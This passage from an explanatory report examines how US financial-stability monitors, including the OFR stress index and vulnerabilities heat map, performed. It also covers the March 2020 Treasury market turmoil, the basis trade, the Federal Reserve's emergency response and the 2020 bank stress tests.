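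Index = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₃x₃₃

Zero means average stress. On December 31, 2018, for example, the VIX, a measure of expected share price swings, was 0.79 standard deviations above its average. Its weight was 0.254, so it added about 0.20 to the index. The contributions of all 33 variables added up to 0.27, so stress was slightly above average.

Staff do not recalculate old values when they update the index, so each value reflects only what markets had shown by that date. This makes the index a fair record of conditions at the time. Its main limitation is that an official watching it in early 2007 could not have learned that the calm was dangerous, because it stood at about −5, far below average. The index rose sharply that summer and peaked in October and November 2008, and over that period the official could have seen the strain spread from volatility and funding to credit and share prices.

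### A heat map of vulnerabilities

The OFR introduced its Financial System Vulnerabilities Monitor in 2017 to give earlier warning. It is a heat map, a table in which colours show how high each indicator is. The 2018 version has 58 indicators in six categories: the wider economy, markets, credit, solvency and leverage, funding and liquidity, and contagion.

Each quarter, staff rank every indicator's current value against its history since 1990, or since the data began if that was later. If an indicator has 100 quarters of data and the latest value ranks 90th from least to most worrying, its score is 90 percent. Scores in the top sixth, above about 83 percent, are red, and five other colours divide the rest equally. To score a category, staff average its indicators' scores and rank that average against its past values.

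The colours need interpretation. For example, the inflation indicator measures how far inflation is from 2 percent in either direction, and it moved from light green to dark yellow in the second quarter of 2017 because inflation had fallen. The OFR's analysts were not very worried, because people still expected inflation to be close to 2 percent.

Averaging can also hide a problem when one indicator is red and several others are green. McLaughlin and colleagues considered raising a category's score when its indicators disagreed, which would have given earlier signals before 2007. They kept the plain average because the adjustment could make a category look safer when all its indicators were fairly bad than when only some were. For example, if five indicators all score 80 percent, the standard deviation is zero and the score stays at 80. If three score 90 and two score 30, the average is only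 66, but adding one standard deviation raises it to about 95.

The monitor's omissions are more serious. In 2018, it left out hedge fund leverage because the data did not go back far enough. It also omits the risk of runs on money market funds. That risk comes from the way the funds work and hardly changes from one quarter to the next, so a method that compares each quarter with the past cannot detect it.

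### How well the measures perform

Testing a warning measure requires two figures. The hit rate is the share of crises, or of the periods just before them, in which the measure gave an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of other periods in which it did so. Lowering the alarm threshold usually raises both rates.

Monin tested the Financial Stress Index on daily data from 2000 to August 2017. A day counted as stressful if it fell within four weeks of a major government intervention in the United States or, from 2010, the eurozone. About a quarter of the days met this definition. The index scored 0.76 on the area under the curve, a measure that combines the hit and false-alarm rates at every possible threshold. This means that the index would be higher on a randomly chosen stressful day than on a randomly chosen other day 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

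This is a decent result for a measure of present stress. It may somewhat overstate the index's accuracy, because governments often intervene when market prices look alarming, and the index consists of market prices. It is also little evidence that the index gives early warning, because the "stressful" days include the four weeks after each intervention. Monin did find that high readings help predict weaker economic activity, but he also cites research showing that stress indexes are difficult to forecast.

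The evidence on early warning is thinner. Brownlees and Engle reported that SRISK already ranked Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the most dangerous firms in early 2005. All five later failed or needed government help. But a ranking can correctly identify the firms that would be in trouble in a crisis without predicting when one will come.

In McLaughlin and colleagues' heat map, important indicators of property prices, mortgage credit, and banks' capital and liquidity showed growing vulnerability three to five years before the crisis. Key measures of funding risk, trading liquidity and contagion between firms gave no signal until the stress had begun. The heat map was therefore best at detecting the housing boom and worst at detecting the run and its spread, which officials in 2008 also found hardest to understand.

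Even the success is weaker evidence than it seems, because the indicators were tested on the same crisis that the staff had partly used to choose them. The staff began with more than 200 possible indicators, and where several measured the same weakness, they preferred the one that gave the earliest signal.

The scores also use data from after the date being scored. If an indicator rose every quarter for 15 years until a crisis began, staff scoring it afterwards would mark only the last ten quarters red, which would look like a warning two and a half years ahead. But at the time, each new value would have been the highest so far, so the indicator would have been red for all 15 years, and officials would probably have stopped paying attention to it. McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that their heat map does not show what officials would have seen at the time.

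The design also produces false alarms. Every indicator is red for a sixth of its history, so with 58 indicators, about ten will be red in an average quarter whether or not a crisis is near. This is acceptable if red means that someone should investigate, as the OFR intends, but red readings would be a poor basis for automatically raising capital requirements.

Because crises are rare, even an accurate measure would produce mostly false alarms. If a country has four crises in a century, and an alarm counts as correct in the three years before each one, then an alarm would be correct in 12 years and false in the other 88. A measure with a hit rate of 75 percent and a false-alarm rate of 25 percent would give 9 correct alarms and 22 false ones. These rates are also hard to estimate from so few crises. The OFR requires each indicator's data to cover at least two US recessions, but only one of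 the two between 2001 and 2018 came with a systemic financial crisis.

Researchers can learn more from that one crisis by using better data. *SAFE* (Oet, Eiben and colleagues, 2011) describes an early-warning model, built at the Cleveland Fed, that relates financial stress to imbalances at large banks, partly using confidential supervisory records. The records should help, but outsiders cannot repeat the test without them, and there are still few crises to fit the model to.

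Behaviour also changes between crises. For example, securities dealers replaced unsecured borrowing with repo after 1990. Even market prices can become unreliable. The stress index originally used several variables derived from LIBOR, an interest rate at which banks said they could borrow from one another. Some banks tried to manipulate LIBOR during the crisis, and regulators later phased it out. The OFR has since replaced those variables, as *Transition to Alternative Reference Rates in OFR Financial Stress Index* describes.

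A successful warning can also make an indicator's accuracy harder to measure. If an indicator turns red and officials prevent a crisis by making banks raise capital, a researcher will later count a false alarm. The record can never fully separate such warnings from mistaken ones.

Lehnert suggested adding quicker and more flexible inquiries to the standard data, such as looking for unusually high profits. A firm that earns much more than its competitors from an apparently safe business may be taking a risk that no indicator covers. It may also be well run, so someone would have to ask how it makes the money.

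## March 2020: how the market turmoil ran and was stopped

The COVID-19 pandemic was the first severe test of the post-crisis system. American share prices reached a record high on February 19, 2020. Two days later Italy locked down several northern towns, and investors around the world began selling risky assets.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, divides the next month into two phases in its *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020). In the first, which lasted until about March 11, investors sold shares and bought government bonds in an ordinary flight to safety. A bond's yield, the annual return to a new buyer, falls when demand raises the bond's price. The yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds fell from about 1.5 percent at the start of February to 1.16 percent at the end of the month and 0.57 percent on March 9.

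Then investors started selling Treasury bonds too. *The Treasury market in spring 2020 and the response of the Federal Reserve* (Vissing-Jorgensen, 2021) documents that the ten-year yield rose by 0.64 percentage points between March 9 and 18 while share prices kept falling. A rise of that size lowers the price of a ten-year bond by about 6 percent. Investors sold because they urgently needed cash, and the paper finds no sign that they had lost confidence in the US government.

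Trading became difficult. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell, widened beyond its 2008 levels in some government bond markets. The quantity of ten-year Treasury bonds that traders could buy or sell at quoted prices fell to a record low, 93 percent below its February average. Conditions were worst for older issues, which trade less often than newly auctioned ones. On March 16 the S&P 500 share index fell 12 percent, its largest one-day drop since 1987.

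### Why so many needed cash at once

Companies that expected to lose revenue tried to borrow before they ran short of cash. Few investors would buy their commercial paper if it matured in more than a few days, so the companies turned to their banks. In the two weeks to March 25, American and European companies drew at least $124 billion from their credit lines.

Investors also ran from prime money market funds, which lend to companies and banks. They withdrew $125 billion in March, or 11 percent of these funds' assets. Withdrawals reached about 30 percent of assets at the prime funds open to institutional investors. Funds that hold government debt took in more than $800 billion.

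A rule adopted after the 2008 run may have made the 2020 run worse. It let a prime fund charge investors a fee for withdrawing, or block withdrawals entirely, if its liquid (easily sold) assets fell below 30 percent of the total. For example, a fund might have $100 million of assets, of which $38 million is liquid. If investors withdraw $12 million and the fund pays them from its liquid assets, it has $26 million of liquid assets left out of $88 million, just under 30 percent. Investors who foresee this have a reason to withdraw before the fund can charge or block them.

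Bond mutual funds gave their investors a similar reason to withdraw early. The funds promise cash daily but hold bonds that may take longer to sell, and in a falling market the official share price can stay above what the bonds would fetch. Investors who leave first get that higher price at the expense of those who stay. Weekly withdrawals from bond funds reached a record $109 billion in mid-March.

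As prices fell, traders also needed more cash for margin, the money they post to cover losses on derivatives. Clearing houses ask for larger deposits when prices swing more, and most of the increase in March came between March 6 and 13. Some traders had not expected these demands and had to sell assets to meet them.

### The Treasury basis trade

Margin calls did particular damage to hedge funds engaged in the basis trade. A Treasury future is a contract to deliver a Treasury bond on a set date at a price agreed now. Pension funds and mutual funds like to buy futures because they need little money up front, and their demand can push the futures price slightly above the cost of buying a bond and holding it until delivery. A hedge fund earns the difference by buying the bond with repo loans, selling the future and delivering the bond when the contract falls due. Barth and Kahn (2020), in *Basis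 Trades and Treasury Market Illiquidity*, give the profit as:

F − P(1 + r)ᵀ

P is the bond's price today, F the futures price, r the repo rate and T the time until delivery.

An imaginary fund buys $100 million of bonds. Its repo lenders apply a 2 percent haircut, so they lend $98 million and the fund puts in $2 million. It sells futures that will bring in $100.4 million in three months. If the repo interest is $0.3 million, the fund makes $0.1 million, which is 0.1 percent of the bonds' value but 5 percent of its own money.

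The two prices must meet on the delivery date, so a fund that can keep its positions until then is almost certain to make its profit. But it has to pay any losses on its futures in cash every day. On March 12 investors looking for safety rushed into futures, according to Bloomberg's *Before Fed Acted, Leverage Burned Hedge Funds in Treasury Market*, and futures prices rose faster than bond prices. The table shows what happens to the imaginary fund if futures rise by 1.5 percent and bonds by 1 percent.

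| Millions of dollars | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 100 | 101 |
| Repo loans | 98 | 98 |
| Futures loss to pay in cash | 0 | 1.5 |
| Fund's own money left | 2 | 1.5 |
| Bonds this money can support at a 2% haircut | 100 | 75 |

The price gap has moved by only half a percent of the bonds' original value, but the fund has lost a quarter of its money. It has to sell $26 million of bonds and buy back a similar amount of futures, which pushes bond prices down and futures prices up. That widens the gap and causes losses for every other fund with the same position. Economists at the BIS, which central banks own, described the losses caused by the widening gap. The futures exchange added to the pressure by raising the deposits it required. Between February 28 and March 16, it raised them by more than 30 percent on contracts for shorter bonds and by more than 100 percent on those for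 the longest.

*Sizing hedge funds' Treasury market activities and holdings* (Banegas, Monin and Petrasek, 2021) used confidential filings to identify hedge funds that were probably doing the trade, and estimated that they held $664 billion of Treasury securities in February 2020. Banks had once done more of this business, but post-crisis rules typically limited them to about $20 of assets per dollar of capital. A hedge fund borrowing at a 2 percent haircut could hold $50 per dollar.

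Barth and Kahn knew of no hedge fund that defaulted on the trade. *LTCM Redux*, a later study, finds that the funds' financing held up. This is an important difference from Bear Stearns, whose repo lenders left. In 2020 the funds could run short of cash for margin calls on their futures even while their repo lenders stayed.

### Why dealers could not absorb the sales

A dealer that buys a Treasury bond from one investor normally finances the purchase with repo and soon sells the bond to another investor. In March 2020 most customers wanted to sell, so the bonds stayed with the dealers. A bank-owned dealer that takes on another $100 billion of Treasuries needs about $5 billion more capital under a 5 percent leverage limit, because the limit is the same for safe and risky assets.

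Dealers already had little room to buy more Treasuries when the turmoil began. Treasury securities held outside the Fed had grown by more than $3 trillion since the start of 2017, according to Liberty Street Economics, and dealers' holdings had been rising since late 2018. Companies then drew on their credit lines, which used up more of the banks' capacity. Sharp price swings made each bond riskier to hold, so dealers' internal limits tightened. Many traders were also working from home for the first time.

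It is hard to tell how much of this to blame on regulation. The Financial Stability Board says only that the capital rules may have become binding for some banks. US authorities later temporarily exempted Treasuries from the leverage calculation, which suggests they thought the limit mattered. But the capital built up under those rules also kept lenders from doubting the banks as they had in 2008. A looser limit would have helped only if dealers' managers had been willing to use the extra room in such a volatile market.

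### Who sold

Estimates of the sales differ because researchers use different data and count different things. The table includes figures from a blog post, *2020 UST March Madness*.

| Seller | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign holders | Almost $300 billion | Financial Stability Board |
| Foreign holders | $257 billion | Barth and Kahn |
| Large hedge funds, all strategies | $173 billion | Banegas and colleagues |
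| Hedge funds | $94–117 billion | *2020 UST March Madness* |
| Probable basis traders | $148 billion | Banegas and colleagues |
| Basis trades only | Almost $90 billion | Financial Stability Board |

Foreign holders sold the most by all of these estimates, but it is unclear who they were. The Financial Stability Board attributes about a fifth of the sales to central banks and other official institutions. Barth and Kahn attribute $147 billion to them, more than half of the total in their estimate. Official institutions may have been selling to raise dollars for their countries' banks or to support their currencies. Many private sales came from offshore financial centres, where some hedge funds are legally based, so adding the foreign and hedge fund figures would count some sales twice.

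The role of bond mutual funds is also in dispute. The Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade association, says foreign investors sold three to four times as many Treasury bonds in March as the funds did. It also points out that the national accounts subtract bonds that matured during the quarter, although a fund that holds a bond until it is repaid has not sold it.

In another article, the Investment Company Institute compares the funds' daily sales with the bid-ask spread on ten-year Treasuries. The funds sold $2.8 billion on March 6 and $9.6 billion on March 13, but the spread widened by 0.04 percentage points on each day. The institute concludes that the funds did not add substantially to the distress. This evidence is fairly weak, because bonds that a dealer bought earlier in the week still take up room on its balance sheet, so earlier sales can also affect the spread. The institute's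 finding that the trouble began several days before the funds sold heavily is stronger evidence, and suggests that the funds did not start it.

Researchers disagree about both how much hedge funds sold and whether those sales caused the turmoil. Barth and Kahn looked at the bonds that basis traders buy, which are the cheapest ones that a seller may deliver under the futures contract. These bonds became more expensive compared with similar ones, whereas forced sales large enough to clog the market should have made them cheaper. That is good evidence that basis traders' bonds were not the hardest to sell, but dealers who bought them still had less capacity to buy bonds from other sellers.

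The Fed wrote later in 2020 that the evidence for hedge funds as the primary driver "remains weak" (quoted in Tooze 2020). That seems right, but a group could have made a decisive difference without being the primary driver. Suppose dealers could have absorbed $400 billion of bonds, and three groups sold $550 billion between them. The market would have coped if any group that sold at least $150 billion had kept its bonds, even if another group sold more. On the higher estimates, hedge funds were large enough to matter in this way, and because they had borrowed, they were easier to force out of their positions than investors who had not.

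### What the Federal Reserve did

| 2020 | Action |
|---|---|
| March 3 | Cut interest rates by half a percentage point |
| March 12 | Expanded repo lending and extended $60 billion of planned monthly bond purchases to all maturities |
| March 13 | Bought $37 billion of bonds in one day |
| March 15 | Cut rates by a full point, to almost zero; announced purchases of $500 billion of Treasuries and $200 billion of mortgage securities; made dollar loans to five foreign central banks cheaper |
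| March 17 | Announced loans to primary dealers and purchases of commercial paper |
| March 18 | Announced loans to banks that buy assets from money market funds |
| March 19 | Offered dollars to nine more central banks |
| March 23 | Promised to buy Treasuries in whatever amounts were needed; announced support for corporate bonds and consumer loans |
| March 31 | Let foreign central banks borrow dollars against their Treasuries |

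The details for March 12 and 13 come from Advisor Perspectives' *Can the Fed Fix the Treasury Market* (2020).

The large programme of March 15 did not calm the Treasury market. Vissing-Jorgensen finds that yields came down when the Fed increased its actual purchases on March 19. A promise of future purchases can persuade an investor to hold a bond, but it does not help one who has to pay a margin call that afternoon. The Fed bought more than $1 trillion of Treasuries in the first quarter, well above any estimate of a single group's sales.

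The Fed's promise to buy corporate bonds did much to calm that market before any purchases began. The extra yield that investors demanded on company debt began to fall on March 23, but the Fed did not buy any corporate bonds in the open market until May 12. The Office of Financial Research's *Annual Report to Congress 2020* (2020) likewise says that short-term funding markets began to improve before the facilities opened. Investors in these markets probably feared being unable to sell later, and the promise of a credible buyer removed that fear.

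The loans to foreign central banks on March 31 came after most of the selling was over. They addressed the largest group of sellers most directly, because a central bank that can borrow against its Treasuries does not have to sell them.

### How much faster than in 2008

The Fed had designed many of these programmes during the previous crisis. The table counts days from August 9, 2007, when BNP Paribas froze its funds, and from February 21, 2020, when Italy announced its first lockdowns. All dates are announcement dates.

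| Facility | Previous crisis | Days | 2020 | Days | Design in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar swap lines with foreign central banks | December 12, 2007 | 125 | March 15 | 23 | Already standing, then extended |
| Loans to primary dealers | March 16, 2008 | 220 | March 17 | 25 | Revived |
| Loans against money market funds' assets | September 19, 2008 | 407 | March 18 | 26 | Revived |
| Commercial paper purchases | October 7, 2008 | 425 | March 17 | 25 | Revived |
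| Loans to buyers of securitized consumer debt | November 25, 2008 | 474 | March 23 | 31 | Revived |
| Corporate bond purchases | None | | March 23 | 31 | New |
| Repo loans to foreign central banks | None | | March 31 | 39 | New |

The Fed later created programmes for smaller businesses and for states and cities. According to the Belfer Center's *How is the U.S. Federal Reserve Responding*, the Fed used its "entire 2008 crisis playbook in a matter of weeks".

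These counts overstate how much time preparation saved, because the first crisis reached some markets more than a year after it began. Investors started running from money market funds on September 15, 2008, and the Fed announced its loans four days later. In 2020, withdrawals sped up around March 11, and the Fed announced its loans about a week later. Preparation did seem to help with commercial paper. The Fed announced its purchases 22 days after Lehman's bankruptcy in 2008, but only about six days after March 11 in 2020.

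Nor did the revived programmes open sooner once the Fed had announced them.

| Days from announcement to opening | 2008 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to primary dealers | 1 | 3 |
| Loans against money market funds' assets | 3 | 5 |
| Commercial paper purchases | 20 | 28 |

Officials acted faster in 2020 mainly because they spent less time deciding what to do. In 2008 they had to settle, one market at a time, whether the Fed could lend there and on what terms, usually after a firm had failed or nearly failed. By 2020 they had programme designs they had already used and knew were legal, so they could announce support for dealers, companies and money market funds within two days. Investors had also seen these programmes work, which probably made the announcements more convincing.

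*Responses of International Central Banks* credits the faster response to experience, but the nature of the shock also helped. Everyone could see the pandemic, whereas in 2007 banks did not know their own losses. Officials also had less reason to worry that support would reward recklessness, because banks had not caused the shock.

The rescue added $7 trillion to the assets of G7 central banks in eight months, compared with about $3 trillion in the year after Lehman failed. The Financial Stability Board warns that investors may now take less care to keep cash of their own because they expect central banks to step in again. It also notes that the emergency measures did not fix the underlying weaknesses.

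## What the monitors had seen and missed by March 2020

Late in 2019, a few months before the Treasury market seized up, US officials published two broad assessments of the financial system. The Office of Financial Research's *2019 Annual Report to Congress* put the overall risk to stability in a "medium range". In its November stability report, the Federal Reserve called the core of the financial sector resilient and said that vulnerabilities had changed little since May.

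The table compares the monitors' main readings with what happened in March 2020. The Fed's readings come from two chapters of its report, *Leverage in the financial sector* and *Funding risk*.

| Weakness | Assessment in late 2019 | March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge fund borrowing | OFR: leverage at its highest since the data began in 2013. Fed: near the top of its range since 2014 | Funds sold roughly $90 billion to $173 billion of Treasuries, depending on the estimate |
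| Money market funds | Fed: less prone to runs than before the reforms of 2016 | Institutional prime funds lost about 30% of their assets |
| Bond mutual funds | Fed: daily withdrawals from funds with slow-to-sell assets could lead to runs | Record withdrawals of $109 billion in a week |
| Securities dealers | Fed: leverage historically low | Several stopped quoting prices for older Treasuries |
| Banks | Both: capital well above the legal minimum | No large bank failed |

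### Hedge funds, money funds and dealers

The OFR's warning about hedge funds was the best of these. By June 2019 large funds had borrowed more than $3.1 trillion against collateral, $341 billion more than a year earlier, while their investors' money had stayed just under $3.2 trillion. OFR staff described how margin calls could force such funds to sell, which would push prices down and set off margin calls elsewhere. Something close to this happened to the basis traders in March 2020. The staff also said that regulators could not assess the risk because they had "little visibility into the collateral".

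The missing data mattered because the OFR could measure leverage only as an average. Assets per dollar of investors' money rose from 2.0 in June 2018 to 2.13 a year later, or about $416 billion of extra assets on $3.2 trillion of investors' money. That increase could have come from every fund buying 6.5 percent more of whatever it already held, or from a few funds putting about $8 billion of their own money into Treasury basis trades, with $50 of bonds for each dollar. The average would be the same, but the funds in the second case would be much easier to force out of their positions. Data on collateral could have shown which case was closer to the truth.

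The Fed's hedge fund data were older. They came with a three-quarter lag, so the figures in its November 2019 report ran only to the end of 2018, when leverage seemed to have levelled off. (The Fed's measure also counts derivatives, so it is not directly comparable with the OFR's.) The Fed's survey of securities dealers was more current, but its results were reassuring. In September 2019 dealers said that their hedge fund clients had recently reduced their leverage, and that it was about halfway between its 2007 peak and its 2009 low.

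Both agencies had noticed the hedge funds, but gave them little weight in their overall assessments. The OFR rated solvency and leverage risk as low for the system as a whole, citing a measure of financial-sector leverage that was at its lowest since 1945 but excluded hedge funds.

The Fed was partly right about money market funds. The 2016 rules had led many investors to leave prime funds, whose assets fell from about $1.5 trillion in mid-2015 to $400 billion in late 2016. Assets had risen to $732 billion by September 2019, but investors still had much less money in these funds to withdraw in a run than before the reforms. However, the Fed also listed the new withdrawal fees and restrictions as tools to prevent runs, and these may have made the March 2020 run worse.

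The reading of low dealer leverage was accurate but easy to misinterpret. Low leverage made dealers less likely to fail, and none of the big ones did. But low leverage did not show whether dealers could absorb a wave of Treasury sales, which turned out to matter more. The OFR discussed whether dealers would keep trading under stress, but in the context of corporate bonds.

The OFR also rated contagion risk as moderate, partly on the basis of an index it had developed in 2015:

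Contagion Index = connectivity × net worth × (outside leverage − 1)

Connectivity is the share of a firm's unsecured debt that other financial firms hold. Outside leverage is the firm's claims on households and nonfinancial businesses, divided by its net worth. Suppose a bank has a net worth of $100 billion, has lent $900 billion to households and businesses, and owes a tenth of its unsecured debt to other financial firms. Its index is 0.1 × $100 billion × (9 − 1), or $80 billion. This is the loss that could spill over to the rest of the system if the bank defaulted.

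The index measures only what happens after a default, and it had changed little since 2016 for the eight most systemically important US banks. None of those banks defaulted in March 2020, and the trouble spread through prices and margin calls instead.

### The repo strain of September 2019

Officials had also dealt with a somewhat similar strain six months earlier. On September 16 and 17, 2019, the interest rate on overnight repo loans jumped. Companies were withdrawing cash to pay taxes just as dealers and other investors needed cash to pay for newly issued Treasury bonds. The Fed lent through repo, and the pressure eased.

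The Federal Reserve attributed the strain to short-lived changes in supply and demand, at a time when there was more Treasury debt and less cash in the banking system. The Office of Financial Research also called it a temporary shortage. Its staff pointed out that lenders had not lost confidence in any institution or type of collateral, so this was not a run like those of 2007 and 2008. They still thought it showed that repo needed more research.

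These explanations fit the spike itself but left out who was borrowing. In December 2019, three months before the turmoil, the BIS said publicly that hedge funds had amplified the strain in the repo market by borrowing heavily for relative-value trades, which exploit small price differences between similar assets. The Treasury basis trade is one of these. The Fed's figures showed that repo had grown by 21.6 percent in a year, to $3.9 trillion, largely because of loans against Treasuries.

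Officials could not fairly be expected to have fixed this by March, given how long it later took to collect data on uncleared repo. But they could have asked the largest dealers for a one-time list of what they were lending to hedge funds and against which bonds, as the Fed had surveyed banks about Bear Stearns in 2008.

September may also have made repo lending look like the natural remedy. In March the Fed tried it first, and it largely failed. In the transcript of the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 15, 2020*, Lorie Logan, who managed the Fed's market operations, reported that borrowers had taken only about $100 billion of the longer repo loans on offer. Borrowers had been short of cash in September, but the problem in March was that dealers were short of room on their balance sheets, which a loan could not give them.

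### A pandemic on nobody's list

The Fed's November report listed trouble in Europe, trouble in emerging markets and a sharp US slowdown as near-term risks, but not a pandemic. The Office of Financial Research later counted about 30 official stability reports published around the world in 2019, including its own. Most rated risks as moderate. None gave a significant probability to a financial crisis in 2020, and none mentioned that a new pandemic could cause one.

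The risk of a pandemic was already known. Four influenza pandemics had occurred in the previous hundred years, which implies about a 4 percent chance each year and about an 18 percent chance of at least one in five years. In September 2019 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that another influenza pandemic could cost the US economy between $413 billion and $3.79 trillion in a year.

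Officials were also slow to see what the new virus might do. The virus came up 17 times at the FOMC's late January 2020 meeting, according to Axios' *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response* (2026). James Bullard said that, judging by the past, it would be "scary, but temporary". Five weeks later, in early March, the committee held the first of five emergency meetings that month.

This omission is only a limited failing, because the approach assumes that monitors cannot predict most shocks. Several of the weaknesses the reports described did matter in March. A pandemic scenario might have helped monitors see that demands for cash could coincide. Companies, fund investors and foreign central banks all wanted cash in the same fortnight, and a report that covers each weakness in a separate chapter does little to prepare anyone for that. Staff working through a scenario in which most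 businesses lose revenue at once would at least have had reason to ask who would need cash and what they would sell to raise it.

In a press release, the Office of Financial Research (2020) said the pandemic had revealed "limitations in conventional market monitoring". Its director, Dino Falaschetti, suggested that information markets might help. In such markets, people with local knowledge, such as which lenders depend on one another, would have a financial reason to reveal it by trading. This might reveal hidden exposures, but it seems less promising as a warning of a crisis. American share prices were still at a record when the outbreak in China was already well known, and traders in a market for systemic risk could easily have been just as calm.

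### Data by the day and data by the quarter

Once the turmoil began, how much officials could see depended on the source.

| Information | Availability in March 2020 |
|---|---|
| Prices, yields and trading conditions | Same day |
| Accounts from dealers, investors and companies | Same day, by telephone and email |
| Tri-party and centrally cleared repo | Regular data; the OFR's permanent collection of cleared trades had begun in October 2019 |
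| Hedge funds' borrowing and leverage | Three quarters late in the Fed's stability report |
| Uncleared repo between two parties | No permanent collection until December 2024 |

Logan's briefing on March 15 relied heavily on conversations. She passed on reports from "market participants" and primary dealers that several dealers had stopped making markets in older Treasuries, and that sales of commercial paper lasting more than a week had almost dried up on Friday. Banks said companies were drawing on credit lines as a precaution. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, had heard from major companies, including one with a top-tier rating, that they could not borrow as much as they wanted in the commercial paper market.

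These accounts were good enough to identify the sellers. Logan named foreign reserve managers raising cash, hedge funds facing margin calls or cutting their leverage, and asset managers rebalancing their portfolios. Later research, with far better data, found much the same groups. Market participants have an interest in how the Fed responds, and dealers stuck with unwanted bonds had reason to describe conditions as dire, but prices and the dealers' own behaviour supported what they said. When Thomas Barkin, president of the Richmond Fed, asked why prices weren't bringing buyers and sellers together, Logan explained that the Fed had learned from weak demand for its loans that dealers did not want to finance more bonds, so it would have to buy some from them.

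Calls could not tell the Fed the amounts involved. Patrick Harker, president of the Philadelphia Fed, asked why the Fed should announce a total of $500 billion of Treasury purchases instead of a monthly figure. Logan said the total was probably about right, but staff were not sure and the problem could grow in the coming days. Neel Kashkari, who had worked on the Treasury's "Break the Glass" plan in 2008 and now ran the Minneapolis Fed, asked whether the Fed should promise to buy as much as the market needed. The Fed made that promise eight days later.

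Position data would have helped with this decision. An official who knew on March 15 that probable basis traders held an estimated $664 billion of Treasuries would have had good reason to doubt that $500 billion of purchases was enough, even though those traders sold only part of their holdings. But with the same lag as in the Fed's stability report, hedge fund figures for March would have arrived around the end of the year.

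The economic forecasts were much further off than the market reports. Stacey Tevlin, a senior Fed economist, presented two scenarios at the same meeting. Unemployment reached 4.3 percent in the first and rose above 6.5 percent by the end of the year in the second. She warned that the first might be too mild, and said she had seen no private forecast as bad as the second. Richard Clarida, the Fed's vice chair, still expected the country to avoid a recession. Eric Rosengren, who had asked doctors in Boston about infection rates, expected one.

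Unemployment reached 14.7 percent in April. The Fed's staff had no recent episode to learn from, and Beth Anne Wilson, who led its international economists, said they were relying unusually heavily on judgement and nonstandard data. But the Fed did not need a good unemployment forecast to see that the Treasury market had stopped working.

### The stress scenario and the real recession

The Fed designed the 2020 scenario for its annual bank stress test in late 2019 and published it in early February. In the scenario, unemployment peaked at 10 percent, share prices fell by half and house prices fell by roughly a quarter. Actual unemployment passed 10 percent within two months.

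The Office of Financial Research concluded that the pandemic's disruptions were "worse than the most severe stress tests projected". That was true of job losses and the speed of the disruptions, but not of everything that hurts a bank. By June share prices had recovered much of their fall, and the Fed considered its assumptions about property prices conservative. The 2009 scenario had erred in the same direction.

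In early April Fed staff wrote three harsher scenarios with different recoveries. In the V-shaped one the economy rebounded quickly, in the U-shaped one it stayed weak for longer, and in the W-shaped one a second outbreak caused another recession. In June the Fed published the results in *Assessment of Bank Capital during the Recent Coronavirus Event* (2020).

| | February scenario | V-shaped | U-shaped | W-shaped |
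|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10.0% | 19.5% | 15.6% | 16.0% |
| Fall in GDP, peak to trough | 8.5% | 10.0% | 13.8% | 12.4% |
| Loan losses over nine quarters | $430 billion | $560 billion | $700 billion | $680 billion |
| Share of loans lost | 6.3% | 8.2% | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| Lowest capital ratio, 33 banks together | 9.9% | 9.5% | 8.1% | 7.7% |
| Lowest capital ratio, bank at the 25th percentile | 8.0% | 7.5% | 5.5% | 4.8% |

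The banks began with capital of 12.0 percent of risk-weighted assets, against a legal minimum of 4.5 percent. The W-shaped recession reduced capital more than the U-shaped one, despite causing smaller losses. Its second slump came late, so at the end of the period banks had to set aside reserves for heavy losses still to come.

The Fed already had loan data, models and staff for the exercise. But the models could not represent an economy in which travel had nearly stopped, so staff adjusted them by hand. They assumed that 80 percent of hotel rooms were empty, lowered the credit ratings of borrowers in the worst-hit industries by a full letter grade, and added 12 percent to each bank's corporate loans because companies had drawn on their credit lines. Fed examiners found that many banks were also using models outside the conditions they had built them for, and filling the gaps with judgement.

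The stress test results came out on June 25, more than three months after the worst week in the Treasury market. A stress test is therefore of little use for following a panic, but this one informed the Federal Reserve's (2020) decision to suspend large banks' share buybacks for the third quarter, limit their dividends and require new capital plans. Buybacks had recently made up about 70 percent of large banks' payouts to shareholders, although most banks had already stopped them in March.

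The Fed had published each bank's results in 2009, but it published only totals and ranges for the three new scenarios. Investors were much less worried about the banks this time, so there was less to gain from naming the weak ones.

### Capital or rescue

When the June results came out, Randal Quarles, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that the banks had been "a source of strength" and could withstand even the harshest shocks. Part of his claim is well supported. Companies drew heavily on their credit lines in March, and the banks supplied the money. Depositors and other lenders did not run from the large banks as they had in 2008. Most of this happened before Congress passed its main relief law on March 27, so aid to households and businesses cannot explain it, though the Fed was already intervening heavily in markets.

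The stress tests deserve some credit for the capital behind that confidence, but other post-crisis rules also raised capital, and nobody can cleanly separate the effects. According to the Federal Reserve, several large banks were also telling investors in autumn 2019 that they aimed to lower their capital ratios by 1 to 2 percentage points.

The events of 2020 did not show whether the banks could have absorbed the loan losses of a deep recession. The government sent money to households and small businesses, expanded unemployment benefits and let borrowers postpone payments. Loan losses stayed far below the estimates in any of the June scenarios. The Federal Reserve said that many banks' own capital forecasts depended strongly on whether Congress would provide more aid.

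SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, drew a different conclusion from the same facts. Its *Unpacking the Federal Reserve's COVID-19 Sensitivity Analysis* criticizes the Fed for ignoring $6 trillion of government support, and argues that the results showed the banks' strength even so. The criticism is fair if the June scenarios were meant to show what was likely to happen. But the omission also makes the scenarios useful here, because they are the closest thing to an estimate of how the banks would have done without the support.

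On that reading, the banks as a group would have survived, but some would have been in serious difficulty. In the W-shaped recession, the ratios of about a quarter of the 33 would have fallen to 4.8 percent or less. That figure leaves out dividends and buybacks in the first half of 2020, which the Fed said would have lowered the group's ratio by about half a point. If the bank at the 25th percentile had lost the same half point, it would have ended at 4.3 percent, below the legal minimum. Quarles's statement about the harshest shocks was too confident for those banks.

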